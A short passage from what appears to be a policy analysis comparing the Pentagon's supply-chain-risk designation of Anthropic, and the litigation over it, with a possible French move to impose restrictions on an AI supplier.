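The parallel is limited because the Pentagon was rejecting its supplier's restrictions, whereas France would be imposing restrictions on its supplier. The designation also restricts only certain US government purchases and does not stop a lab from accepting conditions abroad. In the California case, the Justice Department said that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

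The appeals ruling may not last either. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court will probably agree. But even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude, so a lab would still have to weigh its American military sales against any restriction France wanted it to build into the model.
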